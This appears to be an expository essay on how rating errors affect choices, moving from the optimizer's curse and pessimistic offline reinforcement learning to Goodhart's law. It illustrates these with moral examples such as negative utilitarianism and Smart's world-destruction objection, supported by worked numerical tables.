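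A rating equals an option's true value plus the rating error, so anyone who sorts options by rating sorts them partly by error, whatever their intent. Someone who rewords a maxim until it passes Kant's test has a motive to find a false positive, but an honest official who ranks plans and picks the top one will also tend to pick an overrated plan.

A larger example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 1,001 plans, worth −200, −199.7, −199.4 and so on up to 100. A principle rates 991 of them correctly and misrates the other ten by 300 points each, all in the same direction. The table gives the loss when the ten errors fall on random plans and when they fall where they do the most harm.

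| Ten errors of 300 points | Average loss if they fall at random | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Undervaluation errors | 0.003 | 3 |
| Overvaluation errors | 27 | 297.3 |

Ten undervaluation errors do the most harm when they fall on the ten best plans, and even then the optimizer picks the eleventh best, which is worth 97. If the errors fall at random, they usually miss the best plan and do no harm. But ten overrated plans rank at the top wherever the errors fall, because they are rated 100 or more and no correctly rated plan exceeds 100.

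An overrated winner can still be a fairly good plan. When the overvaluation errors fall at random, the chosen plan is worth about 73 on average, because the ratings still put the best of the ten overrated plans first. The loss approaches 300 only when the principle overrates the worst plans. The principle that counts only pleasure and pain tends to do this, because it overrates a plan by exactly the amount of knowledge and autonomy the plan destroys. So if two plans bring equal pleasure, the worse one is more overrated.

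Buckman and colleagues give another reason to expect the best-rated option to be bad. They argue that most real tasks have very many bad options, fewer mediocre ones and only a few good ones, and that the decision-maker knows little about most of them. If large errors are spread widely over such a set, most of the seriously overrated options will be bad.

### Rating options by a lower bound

If overvaluation is the costly kind of error, an optimizer can try to avoid it by underrating everything that is uncertain. Suppose that we replace the rating U with a cautious rating L that is never higher than the true value, and then choose the option with the highest L. The chosen option is not overrated, so the overvaluation bracket is zero or negative and we can drop it:

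V(a*) − V(â) ≤ V(a*) − L(a*)

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) derives this bound for the strategy, which researchers call pessimism. The guarantee depends only on how far the best option's cautious rating falls below its true value, so underrating the other options doesn't weaken it.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) is a well-known statement of the idea. In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer program learns which actions bring the most reward. In offline RL, it cannot try actions out and has to learn from an existing record, such as hospital files or logs of human driving. The record may contain thousands of examples of one action and only one of another. An action with few examples can have a high average reward by luck, and a program that picks the highest average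 will choose it. Jin and colleagues call the part of the loss caused by such choices "spurious correlation". They call the part caused by error about the best course of action "intrinsic uncertainty", and they prove that no method can eliminate it.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from each estimate, with larger penalties where there is less data. Let Γ(x) be a penalty at least as large as the error in U(x), whether U(x) is too high or too low. Then L(x) = U(x) − Γ(x) is at most V(x) and at least V(x) − 2Γ(x). Choosing the option with the highest L(x) therefore loses at most 2Γ(a*), twice the penalty on the best option. Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for long sequences of actions, where the limit is twice the sum of the penalties expected along the best course of action. Pessimism deducts for uncertainty, whereas programs that can experiment often add a bonus for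 it to encourage trying new things.

Buckman and colleagues had argued for the same principle a few months earlier, with an example that resembles a row of 1,000 slot machines. The first machine pays out 99% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The record covers 10,000 plays of the first machine and one play of each of the others. At least one bad machine almost certainly paid out on its only play, which gives it a perfect average, while the first machine almost certainly failed at least once. A person who picks the highest average will therefore nearly always choose a bad machine. About 989 of the bad machines have an average of 0, which slightly underrates them but does no harm. The whole loss comes from the roughly ten that paid out. A person who picks the highest lower bound will almost always choose the first machine, because a single success is weak evidence.

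The general idea of planning for the worst case is older. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite Heger's 1994 learning method, which maximizes the worst possible result, and 2005 research on plans that allow for errors in a model of the world. More recently, researchers have applied pessimism to language models that write several answers and submit the one with the highest score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the scores of unusual answers and test the method in experiments. For a related method, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives a guarantee that requires good data about the best answer but not about every possible answer.

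### What a reliable lower bound requires

The bound has to hold for all options at once. Suppose each cautious rating has a 97.5% chance of being low enough. Among 1,000 options, about 25 will have ratings that are too high, and the optimizer will tend to choose from those. Jin and colleagues therefore require a high probability that every estimate is within its penalty of the true value.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how much to lower ratings as the number of options grows. If extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, subtracting a penalty of σ × √(2 ln(k/δ)) from each rating keeps all *k* ratings below the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, the penalty is about 2.4 standard deviations for one option, 4.5 for a thousand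 and 5.8 for a million. The penalty grows slowly, but setting it requires knowing how large the errors tend to be.

The true hypothesis also has to be among those we consider. Li and colleagues construct a lower bound by collecting all hypotheses that fit the data reasonably well and rating each option at its lowest value under any of them. If the true hypothesis is in the set, no option's rating can exceed its true value. The agent in Cohen and Hutter similarly assumes the worst case among its most probable models of the world, and its guarantees depend on the true model being among those it started with.

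In ethics, the hypotheses could be rival moral principles. Suppose the government in the earlier example accepts that knowledge and autonomy may matter but does not know how much. It rates each policy by P + wK, where the true weight *w* is 1. If it considers every weight from 0 to 2, the lowest rating is −200 for the files (at *w* = 0) and −490 for sedation (at *w* = 2). The clinics rate 98 at every weight, so they win, and the loss is 2. But if the government considers only weights from 0 to 0.03, the lowest rating for sedation is 101, so sedation beats the clinics even though the government has been as pessimistic as its assumptions allow.

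Finally, the bound should be close to the true value for at least one good option. Rating every option at minus one million would never overrate any of them, but it would give no reason to choose one over another. Buckman and colleagues warn against "blind pessimism", which subtracts the same large amount from every option's rating. The penalty has to be larger for options whose ratings are less reliable.

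### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic optimizer, which rates each option by its worst case, can miss a good option even when one is available. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a program that must pick a good answer from several candidates, where every answer is either good (1) or bad (0). If each candidate is bad under at least one hypothesis that fits the data, all of them get a worst-case rating of 0, so the ratings don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The same problem arises in ethics when each option is wrong under at least one plausible principle. Hanneke and colleagues instead train the program to compare answers in pairs and then run a tournament among the candidates.

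A pessimist also avoids the unfamiliar. Cohen and Hutter see this as partly an advantage, since they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause certain kinds of event that have not happened before. But such an agent would learn little by itself, so they give it a mentor, possibly a human, and it sometimes lets the mentor choose. Over time, the agent's own choices become at least about as good as the mentor's, and it asks the mentor to choose less and less often.

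Xiao and colleagues question whether pessimism is the best policy. For choosing one option using a fixed record of data, they compare it with using unadjusted averages and with optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. All three have nearly the same worst-case guarantee. Pessimism does well if the record contains plenty of data on at least one good option. If it contains plenty of data on the bad options and almost none on the good ones, a pessimistic rule picks a bad option, while an optimistic rule picks a good one.

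They still find a reason to favour pessimism when there are many options. If the five of ten options that have plentiful data are selected at random, the pessimist has a better guarantee than the optimist in at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. In moral matters, however, the options people know well are not a random selection. A society that has always lived under a bad institution has plenty of experience of it and may have none of the alternatives.

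## When do wrongly forbidden options matter after all?

A mistaken prohibition matters little to an optimizer if something nearly as good remains available and rejecting an option does no harm in itself. Neither condition always holds. A person may have only two options, or a principle may forbid every good option at once. People who condemn an act may also try to stop it or punish those who do it.

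### When good options are few

With only two options, underrating the better one does as much harm as overrating the worse one by the same amount. In the earlier example with options worth 100, 98 and −190, the optimizer lost only 2 points when the principle underrated the best option by 300. Without the option worth 98, it would take the one worth −190 and lose 290 points, as much as it loses when the principle overrates that option by 300.

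To see how the cost depends on the number of options, suppose that a principle wrongly forbids half of them at random and rates the others correctly. Suppose also that the true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of the best of *n* options is then

n × ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single option is worth less than x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general version of this integral, which also covers the second best option, the third best and so on.

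| Number of options | Expected best with no prohibition | Expected best with half forbidden at random | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.04 | 0.20 |

With 1,000 options, the prohibition leaves the best one available half the time, and otherwise it usually leaves one of the next few, which are nearly as good. With two options, it leaves only one, so the person has no choice. If a principle forbade 990 of the 1,000 options at random, the best remaining option would still have an expected value of 1.54, well above the 0.56 that someone with two options and no prohibition can expect.

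These losses are measured in standard deviations, so a small number can represent a large harm. If the number of lives saved varies across options with a standard deviation of 1,000, a loss of 0.20 means about 200 deaths.

The loss is also larger if a few options are far better than the rest. Suppose every option is worth at least 1 and has a 1/x² chance of being worth more than x. The expected best of 1,000 options is then about 56, and forbidding a random half lowers it to about 40. Under this distribution, the prohibition reduces the expected best value by about 29% for any number of options larger than a handful.

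But moral principles forbid acts that share some feature, rather than acts at random, so a mistaken principle can remove a whole class of good options. Suppose a patient is bleeding to death. A rule that wrongly excluded half of the suitable blood donors would probably not harm him, because he needs only a few. A rule against transfusion excludes every donor, and the doctor may have no other way to save him.

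Having many other options does little to make up for such a loss. Suppose there are two classes of 500 options, the values within each class have a standard deviation of 1, and the options in one class are worth 2 points more on average. Forbidding the better class lowers the expected value of the best available option from about 5.04 to 3.04. Doubling the number of options in the other class would recover only 0.20 of the 2 points lost.

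### When a principle underrates everything that exists

A principle can also underrate every option in which life goes on as usual. The best-known example comes from an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that people should minimize suffering and need not promote happiness. Karl Popper had proposed replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) with the case of a ruler who has a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using the weapon would prevent the suffering that some people would otherwise go through, so negative utilitarianism makes using it the ruler's duty. Smart thinks we would certainly regard it as wicked.

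Suppose happiness and suffering both count, so an option's true value is its happiness minus its suffering. Negative utilitarianism rates the option by its suffering alone. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Rating (U) | True value (V) | Rating error (U − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 100 | 40 | −40 | 60 | −100 |
| Cure more diseases | 110 | 25 | −25 | 85 | −110 |
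| Destroy the world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler destroys the world and loses 85 points, even though the principle doesn't overrate any option. A thousand more good options would not help, because each would contain at least a little suffering, so the principle would rate it below zero.

This is consistent with the claim that an optimizer tends to choose overrated options. Adding 110 to every rating would not change the ruler's choice, but the principle would then rate the cure correctly, overrate carrying on by 10, and overrate destruction by 110. Whether we say it underrates life or overrates destruction depends on where we put zero on the rating scale. Similarly, a reformer who sees only the faults of existing institutions will overrate every alternative by comparison.

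Popper had two further principles, which Smart summarizes as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". They might rule out the weapon, since a ruler who kills everyone seems both intolerant and tyrannical. Smart answers that tyranny is wrong largely because of the misery it causes in the long run, and there would be no long run if the world were destroyed. If the two principles don't depend on the duty to minimize suffering, they conflict with it, and Smart thinks that anyone who takes that duty seriously should put it first.

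Ordinary utilitarianism does better here, according to Smart, because it counts the happiness of the lives destroyed. Knutsson (2017), who defends negative utilitarianism in *The World Destruction Argument*, disputes this advantage. If someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with slightly happier beings, ordinary utilitarianism would require it. If the replacement increased suffering but increased happiness more, ordinary utilitarianism would still require the killing, while negative utilitarianism would forbid it. Knutsson concludes that the objection gives no reason to prefer the ordinary version. Both versions could still be wrong. For instance, if killing is bad in a way that neither counts, both overrate it.

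Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. People accept that a vet may put down an injured animal and that a police officer may shoot someone who is about to murder others. Creating more happiness seems a much weaker excuse for killing.

A further reply is that killing everyone would probably not minimize suffering in practice. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer, and no one would be left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again. Negative utilitarians also have tactical reasons to cooperate with people who want the world to continue. These points make it less likely that anyone will face the ruler's choice, but they do not change what the principle implies about Smart's case, in which the weapon works by stipulation. Knutsson also rejects the reply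 that good utilitarians would train themselves never to consider such an act, since the act could still be right by their own standard.

The most direct reply is that the table's ratings contain no error. Knutsson holds that positive well-being does not exist. He reports that even his major accomplishments brought him mainly relief, and nothing he would call better than neutral. If he is right, the happiness column should contain only zeros, and negative utilitarianism rates all three options correctly. He grants that other people describe their experiences differently, and suspects that the dispute rests on fundamental judgments about how to classify those experiences. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead revises the principle to avoid a duty to end all sentient life, replacing its hedonistic theory of value with one based on needs, including the need not to suffer.

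### When people act on the condemnation

So far we have assumed that people who condemn an act only avoid doing it themselves, but many also want to stop others from doing it. An agent-relative principle such as "do not lie" only requires people to be truthful themselves, while an agent-neutral principle such as "minimize lying" also gives them a reason to prevent other people's lies.

Suppose an evening of cards is worth 10 points to each player, but a principle wrongly rates it at −40. A woman who merely obeys the principle reads a book instead. If the book is worth 8 points to her, the error leaves her 2 points worse off. An official who wants to minimize card-playing can close the card houses by force, which leaves each player with no game and 15 points' worth of fear and fines. By his principle, leaving the players alone rates −40 each and stopping them rates −15, so he stops them. Leaving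 them alone is actually worth 10 each, so every player ends up 25 points worse off. With a million players, the loss is 25 million points.

The principle correctly rates the use of force at −15, and its only mistake is to underrate the game by 50 points. But that mistake makes it overrate stopping people from playing by the same amount. Compared with leaving them alone, stopping them is truly worth −25, and the principle rates it at +25.

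People also accept harsher means when they believe they are preventing something worse, as in Knutsson's example of the police officer. An official who thinks that a card game does 40 points of harm would impose almost 40 points of suffering on each player to prevent it. If his principle condemned the game more strongly, he would impose more suffering.

Smart makes a similar point about murder. Negative utilitarianism gives no weight to a man's future happiness but counts his future illnesses and toothaches, so it implies that killing him painlessly would benefit him. It could also justify a somewhat painful killing, such as a stabbing, because the pain would be brief compared with a lifetime of ailments. Smart imagines that the state could license such killings to keep them from causing disorder. Someone who acts on too low a rating of other people's lives may therefore do more than neglect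 to improve them, because the rating gives him a reason to end them.

People can punish others even without believing that it will prevent anything. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and some think that punishing the guilty is good in itself. If someone with this view follows a principle that wrongly condemns card players, he will see value in making them suffer when there is none.

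### When nobody tries the forbidden option

A person who takes an overrated option often finds out that it is worse than expected, so overvaluation errors tend to get corrected. Undervaluation errors can last, because someone who rejects an underrated option usually learns nothing about it. The economist Jerker Denrell and the organization theorist James March called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never do so again, but will not jump on a cold one either.

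The main result of *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) is that learning by repeating whatever has succeeded creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options. A person or organization can therefore seem to dislike risk or change when it has merely learned from experience this way. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias because the learner keeps trying options that began badly, but it also makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

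*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even if people don't avoid a disappointing option completely. Suppose an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice. If the average of those two payoffs is positive, he tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. He then averages all the payoffs he has seen. Across many such learners, the mean of these final averages is −0.141, and about 59% of learners get a negative average.

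The bias arises because later payoffs dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1, they add up to 2, and ten more payoffs averaging zero bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more payoff brings the expected average only to −2/3. A learner who gave up completely after a bad start would have an expected average of about −0.24, by the same calculation.

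Using a prior, which Smith and Winkler recommend as a remedy for the optimizer's curse, helps only partly. Denrell proves that if learners correctly combine their observations with a prior, their beliefs are right on average. But if payoffs and priors are normally distributed and learners take larger samples after a good start, most still end up with a belief below the prior average. The average is right only because the minority who overestimate do so by a larger amount.

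The hot stove effect and the optimizer's curse can occur together. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, study repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. They prove that trying an option more often when it looks good biases its observed average payoff downwards, as long as the option and the number of rounds are fixed in advance. Picking the option with the highest average at the end biases that option's average upwards, so the net bias can go either way. Someone can therefore underrate most of the options and still overrate the one they choose.

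People do not always get stuck in such mistakes. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, asked people to draw balls from two bags that held the same mix of two colours. The first 16 draws took 12 balls from one bag and 4 from the other, which led people to associate the first bag with the more common colour. They then made 84 draws from whichever bag they liked. There were two experiments. One colour earned points in one experiment (300 people) and lost points in the other (301 people), while the other colour never changed the score.

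Only one of the four groups, the people who faced occasional losses, clearly kept the false belief. After all the draws, they still thought on average that the chance of drawing the common colour differed between the bags by 7 percentage points. In the group with frequent gains, the estimated difference was 4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The contrast between the two experiments is therefore modest, but it fits Vanlooy and colleagues' suggestion that people readily credit their own choice when something bad doesn't happen. Followers of a mistaken prohibition may likewise obey it, see that no disaster follows, and conclude that the rule protected them.

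A small loss can add up if no one discovers the mistake. In the earlier example of the secret police files, wrongly keeping the files closed lost 2 points, while wrongly sedating the population lost 290. If these are losses per year, a prohibition that lasts 145 years does as much harm as one year of sedation. The longer the prohibition lasts, the less the comparison favours it, provided that people would soon notice and reverse the overvaluation error. Neither sedating the population nor destroying the world meets that condition, because no one would be able to notice or reverse the error.

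Experience also corrects only some moral mistakes. Someone who condemns dissecting corpses because he thinks it spreads disease could change his mind after seeing it done safely, but that would give him no reason to change his mind if he objects because he thinks it wrongs the dead. People can also learn about a forbidden act without doing it, by watching neighbours who follow other rules or by thinking through imaginary cases. The hot stove effect should therefore be strongest where a whole society shares a prohibition based on a factual mistake.

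### When the principle judges people

People use moral principles to judge one another as well as to choose what to do. A court that tries a hundred defendants must reach a verdict on each, and if it convicts one innocent man, 99 correct verdicts do not reduce the harm to him. The harm a court does is the sum of the harms from all its mistakes, whereas an optimizer's loss depends only on how the option it chose compares with the best one.

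Criminal law usually treats undervaluation errors as worse than overvaluation errors, which is the reverse of the optimizer's view. Convicting an innocent person is an undervaluation error because it rates him worse than he deserves, while acquitting a guilty person is an overvaluation error. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By his ratio, the undervaluation error is at least ten times as bad.

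Choosing among people combines both situations. Denrell describes a firm that prefers graduates of one university and hires fewer from another. If the two universities are equally good, a mistaken preference does the firm little harm, because it still gets good employees. But some graduates of the second university miss out on jobs, and the firm has fewer chances to discover its mistake because it sees fewer of them at work. Vanlooy and colleagues describe the same process at a party, where a guest who talks only to people who look friendly never tests his low opinion of the others. They argue that consistently favouring some social groups in this way helps to maintain stereotypes and discrimination.

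Blame can also do harm without affecting any choice. If a man's neighbours call him a wrongdoer for emptying his savings account on April 15th, he may lose their friendship even though he broke no law and nobody punishes him.

### The conditions for the asymmetry

We can now restate the limit on the loss from undervaluation errors so that it doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero point of the ratings. Let *a\** be the best option and *x* any option, including *a\**. Suppose we can add one constant to all the ratings so that no option is rated above its true value. If *x* is worth *g* less than *a\**, and its adjusted rating is *d* below its true value, the optimizer loses at most *g* + *d*. This follows from the same reasoning that gave a limit of *g* for an accurately rated alternative.

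Undervaluation errors are therefore cheap if all of the following hold:

- For at least one option *x*, both *g* and *d* are small.
- The comparison covers everything the optimizer might do, including leaving things as they are and interfering with other people.
- The true values include the effects on everyone, including anyone whom the optimizer rejects, blames or punishes.
- The choice does not recur so often that a small loss each time adds up to a large one before someone corrects the ratings.

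Smart's ruler fails the first of these conditions. The constant cannot be greater than zero, because any increase would overrate destruction. At zero, *g* + *d* is 125 for carrying on, 110 for the cure and 85 for destruction. The limit is therefore 85, which is exactly what the ruler loses.

Overvaluation errors do much more harm than undervaluation errors only if the optimizer can also carry out some very bad option and the principle overrates that option enough to rank it first. If the worst available option is only 5 points worse than the best, neither kind of error can make a choice more than 5 points worse.

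## How does noise in a rating differ from failure at extremes?

A principle does great harm when it ranks a very bad option first, and whether it tends to do so depends on where its errors occur. They may be scattered randomly over all the options, like those of a measuring instrument, or appear only in unusual cases. Researchers treat both kinds of error as forms of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. For example, if a school pays its teachers according to test scores, the scores may stop showing how much the pupils know.

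Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argues that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) restate more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high rating also selects for upward error. In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a very high rating leads to unusual cases where the ordinary link between rating and true value no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal, as when a person who wants to be taller takes up basketball because players are tall. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as when aspiring professional players lie about their height.

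Basketball also illustrates the first two kinds. The regressional kind arises because height helps a player but is an imperfect guide to skill. The best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, illustrates the extremal kind. He was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces and had little feeling in his feet, so he would have struggled to play at all.

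### A rating as value plus noise

The simplest model of regressional Goodhart is

U = V + X,

where X is noise that averages zero and does not depend on V. Highly rated options tend to have more than their share of both value and noise.

Suppose the true value V and the noise X have the same distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Because the two are interchangeable, each accounts on average for half of any rating. An option rated 10 is therefore worth 5 on average, and an option rated 30 is worth 15. The average shortfall grows from 5 points to 15, but the average true value also triples. If the noise varies more or less than the true values do, the true value's share of the rating is no longer half. For normal distributions, that share is the factor α in Smith and Winkler's correction.

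The selected options are also worth less than the best ones available. If V and X are normally distributed, the top 1% of options by rating are worth 18.8 on average, while the top 1% by true value are worth 26.7.

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains why the people highest in a trait may not be highest in an outcome that depends on it. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated, and that ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and 400 are three above. The most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 400 will be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person is therefore probably not one of the ten, although the ten are richer on average than the 400.

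Lewis applies this to charities. The charity with the highest estimate is unlikely to be the best one, but the donor doesn't know which of the others is better, so it is still the best choice.

### When the highest rating is still the best choice

Garrabrant also says that an optimizer who faces only the regressional kind of Goodhart effect should still take the highest-rated option, because it is better in expectation than lower-rated options. He calls this kind the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the measure and the goal differ at all.

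The advice assumes that the ratings are about equally reliable, though Garrabrant doesn't say so. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Goodhart's Curse* where they are not. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but one of the bad actions gets the highest estimate about 90% of the time. With only one action of each kind, the bad one would get the higher estimate about 38% of the time. Noise alone can therefore make a wider search harmful if it is much greater for the bad options than for the good ones.

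### Two ways to fail in unusual cases

Lewis also considered another explanation, that there can be too much of a good thing. Being very tall might make a basketball player less agile, for instance. He thought such hidden trade-offs were common, but doubted they could explain why extremes diverge for nearly every pair of correlated quantities. Where these trade-offs occur, they are examples of extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen.

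The first is that the rating comes from a model that is too simple. Someone observes ordinary cases, finds a rule that fits them well, and leaves out a term that is too small to notice there. Suppose the true value is

V = U − U²/100.

An option rated 5 is worth 4.75, and a person who has seen only ratings up to 5 could easily mistake the difference for noise. But an option rated 50 is worth 25, an option rated 100 is worth nothing, and an option rated 200 is worth −200. True value peaks at a rating of 50, so above that point an optimizer that chooses higher-rated options gets worse results.

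The second is a change of regime, where the relationship itself differs beyond some point *a*:

V = U + x if U ≤ a, and V = U + y if U > a.

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A moral example is the plan to sedate a whole population, which was rated +60 but had a true value of −40. Suppose that policies which leave people in charge of their own lives are rated correctly, at 50 or below. Every policy rated above 50 works by taking that control away, which makes its true value 100 points lower than its rating. Then *a* is 50, *x* is 0 and *y* is −100. Choosing the policy with the highest rating would be disastrous, because the best policy is rated 50.

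If a model is too simple, very precise observation of ordinary cases could in principle reveal the missing term, because the same formula holds everywhere. But even a perfect understanding of ordinary cases may give no warning of a regime change. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), classifies extremal Goodhart as a special case of being wrong about how one quantity depends on another, and distinguishes relationships that people learned wrongly from those they learned correctly but that no longer hold when they act.

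### Correlated quantities that run into a limit

Garrabrant uses a mathematical example to show how more search can first help and then hurt. In it, U and V are correlated and normally distributed, but only points inside a circle are possible, so U² + V² must be less than some limit. Someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest U.

The table gives figures for a correlation of 0.8, standard deviations of 1 and a circle of radius 3. The second column shows roughly how many points one has to draw to find a rating that high.

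| Rating (U) | Share of points rated at least this high | Highest possible V | Average V | Average V without the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 7 | 2.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 in 85 | 2.24 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.66 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| 2.75 | 1 in 37,000 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 2.20 |
| 2.9 | 1 in a million | 0.77 | 0.58 | 2.32 |

At first, drawing more points raises both U and V, because a point with a high U usually has a high V as well. The average V peaks at about 1.45, where U is about 2.1, roughly the rating of the best of 130 points. Beyond that, the range of V possible within the circle shrinks as U rises. The highest possible rating is 3, and the only point on the circle with that rating has a V of zero. With enough draws, the result depends on the shape of the boundary and no longer on the correlation.

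The last column shows that without the limit, true value would keep rising by 0.8 for every point of rating, leaving only the regressional shortfall. But the circle excludes fewer than 3% of the points in the original distribution, so a person who studied a hundred random points would see a strong correlation between U and V and hardly any sign of the boundary.

Real options face limits like this one because money, time and materials used for one good are not available for another. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives an example with happiness and beauty, in which pursuing happiness alone can leave the world worse than it started.

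### Both kinds of error in one principle

The principle that counts only pleasure and pain can fail both through noise and at extremes. Suppose a council uses it to choose between a concert hall and a swimming pool, and has to guess how many people will use each. The table gives invented figures for these projects and for a third option, sedating everyone. The rating is the council's estimate of pleasure minus pain, and the true value is the actual pleasure minus pain (P) plus the change in knowledge and autonomy (K).

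| Option | Rating (U) | Actual P | K | True value (V) | Rating error (U − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert hall | 17 | 20 | +2 | 22 | −5 |
| Swimming pool | 25 | 18 | +1 | 19 | +6 |
| Sedate everyone | 60 | 60 | −100 | −40 | +100 |

If the council can choose only between the hall and the pool, it builds the pool and loses 3 points. Nearly all of the error comes from misjudging attendance, which better forecasts would have prevented. Omitting knowledge and autonomy hardly matters, because neither project changes them much. If the council can also sedate everyone, it does so and loses 62 points. Better forecasts would not have prevented this mistake, because the council estimated the pleasure exactly right.

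Rough weights can behave like misjudged facts. Neth distinguishes a measure that considers everything relevant but weighs it wrongly from one that leaves something out. Suppose the council knows the actual P of each option but counts K at half its proper weight. It then rates the hall 21 and sedation 10, and correctly chooses the hall. Any weight above about 0.39 gives the same result.

That tolerance depends on the options. A stronger drug might produce 300 points of pleasure and destroy 400 points of knowledge and autonomy. Its true value is −100, but if knowledge and autonomy get half weight, its rating is 100, far above the hall's. An error in the weights that was harmless among ordinary projects now ranks a terrible option first. So whether a flaw acts like noise or like failure at extremes depends partly on what the optimizer can do.

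An omission does not always lead to overrating at the top. If K were unrelated to P, a high rating would give no information about K, and the top-rated option would be overrated no more than the average one. Similarly, Mateusz points out that misjudging random influences does not change which action is best on average if those influences simply add to the outcome. In ordinary life, K may even rise with P, since people who can read and run their own lives tend to be happier. The principle would then underrate many of its top choices. It overrates them when getting still more pleasure requires giving up knowledge or autonomy.

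### Moral systems that agree until the extremes

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a broader argument about moral systems in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), which begins with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. Yet nobody doubts that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Children learn the word "happy" from clear cases like these, which do not settle which measure the word refers to. Two people can therefore have slightly different concepts of happiness and not find out until they compare Finland with Costa Rica.

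Alexander thinks we learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. A system that contradicted such judgments would not have seemed plausible. But if people took each system to its extreme, utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and believers would spend all their time singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

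He compares this to the railway lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which train a passenger takes. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

Alexander doubts that "tails coming apart" is the right description. A person with an exceptionally strong grip still has fairly strong arms, even if someone else's are stronger. But a religious believer would see the utilitarian's ideal universe as an abomination, not as second best. The moral disagreement he describes is therefore extremal, although the phenomenon his essay is named after is regressional.

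His argument weakens one common reason for trusting a principle. If two systems agree on every ordinary case, we can't use those cases to tell which is right about the extremes. Suppose one rates a universe at +1,000 and the other rates it at −1,000. At least one of them must be wrong by 1,000 points or more. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that on most plausible moral views, most of the value we could achieve lies in a narrow range of outcomes. If so, supporters of one system might think a world designed by another had lost nearly everything worth having.

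Alexander says the conceptual problem arises only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our own conception of it. If there are independent moral facts, as realists believe, we should just do what is actually right. But realists still have to find out what that is, and they too have tested their principles mostly on ordinary cases.

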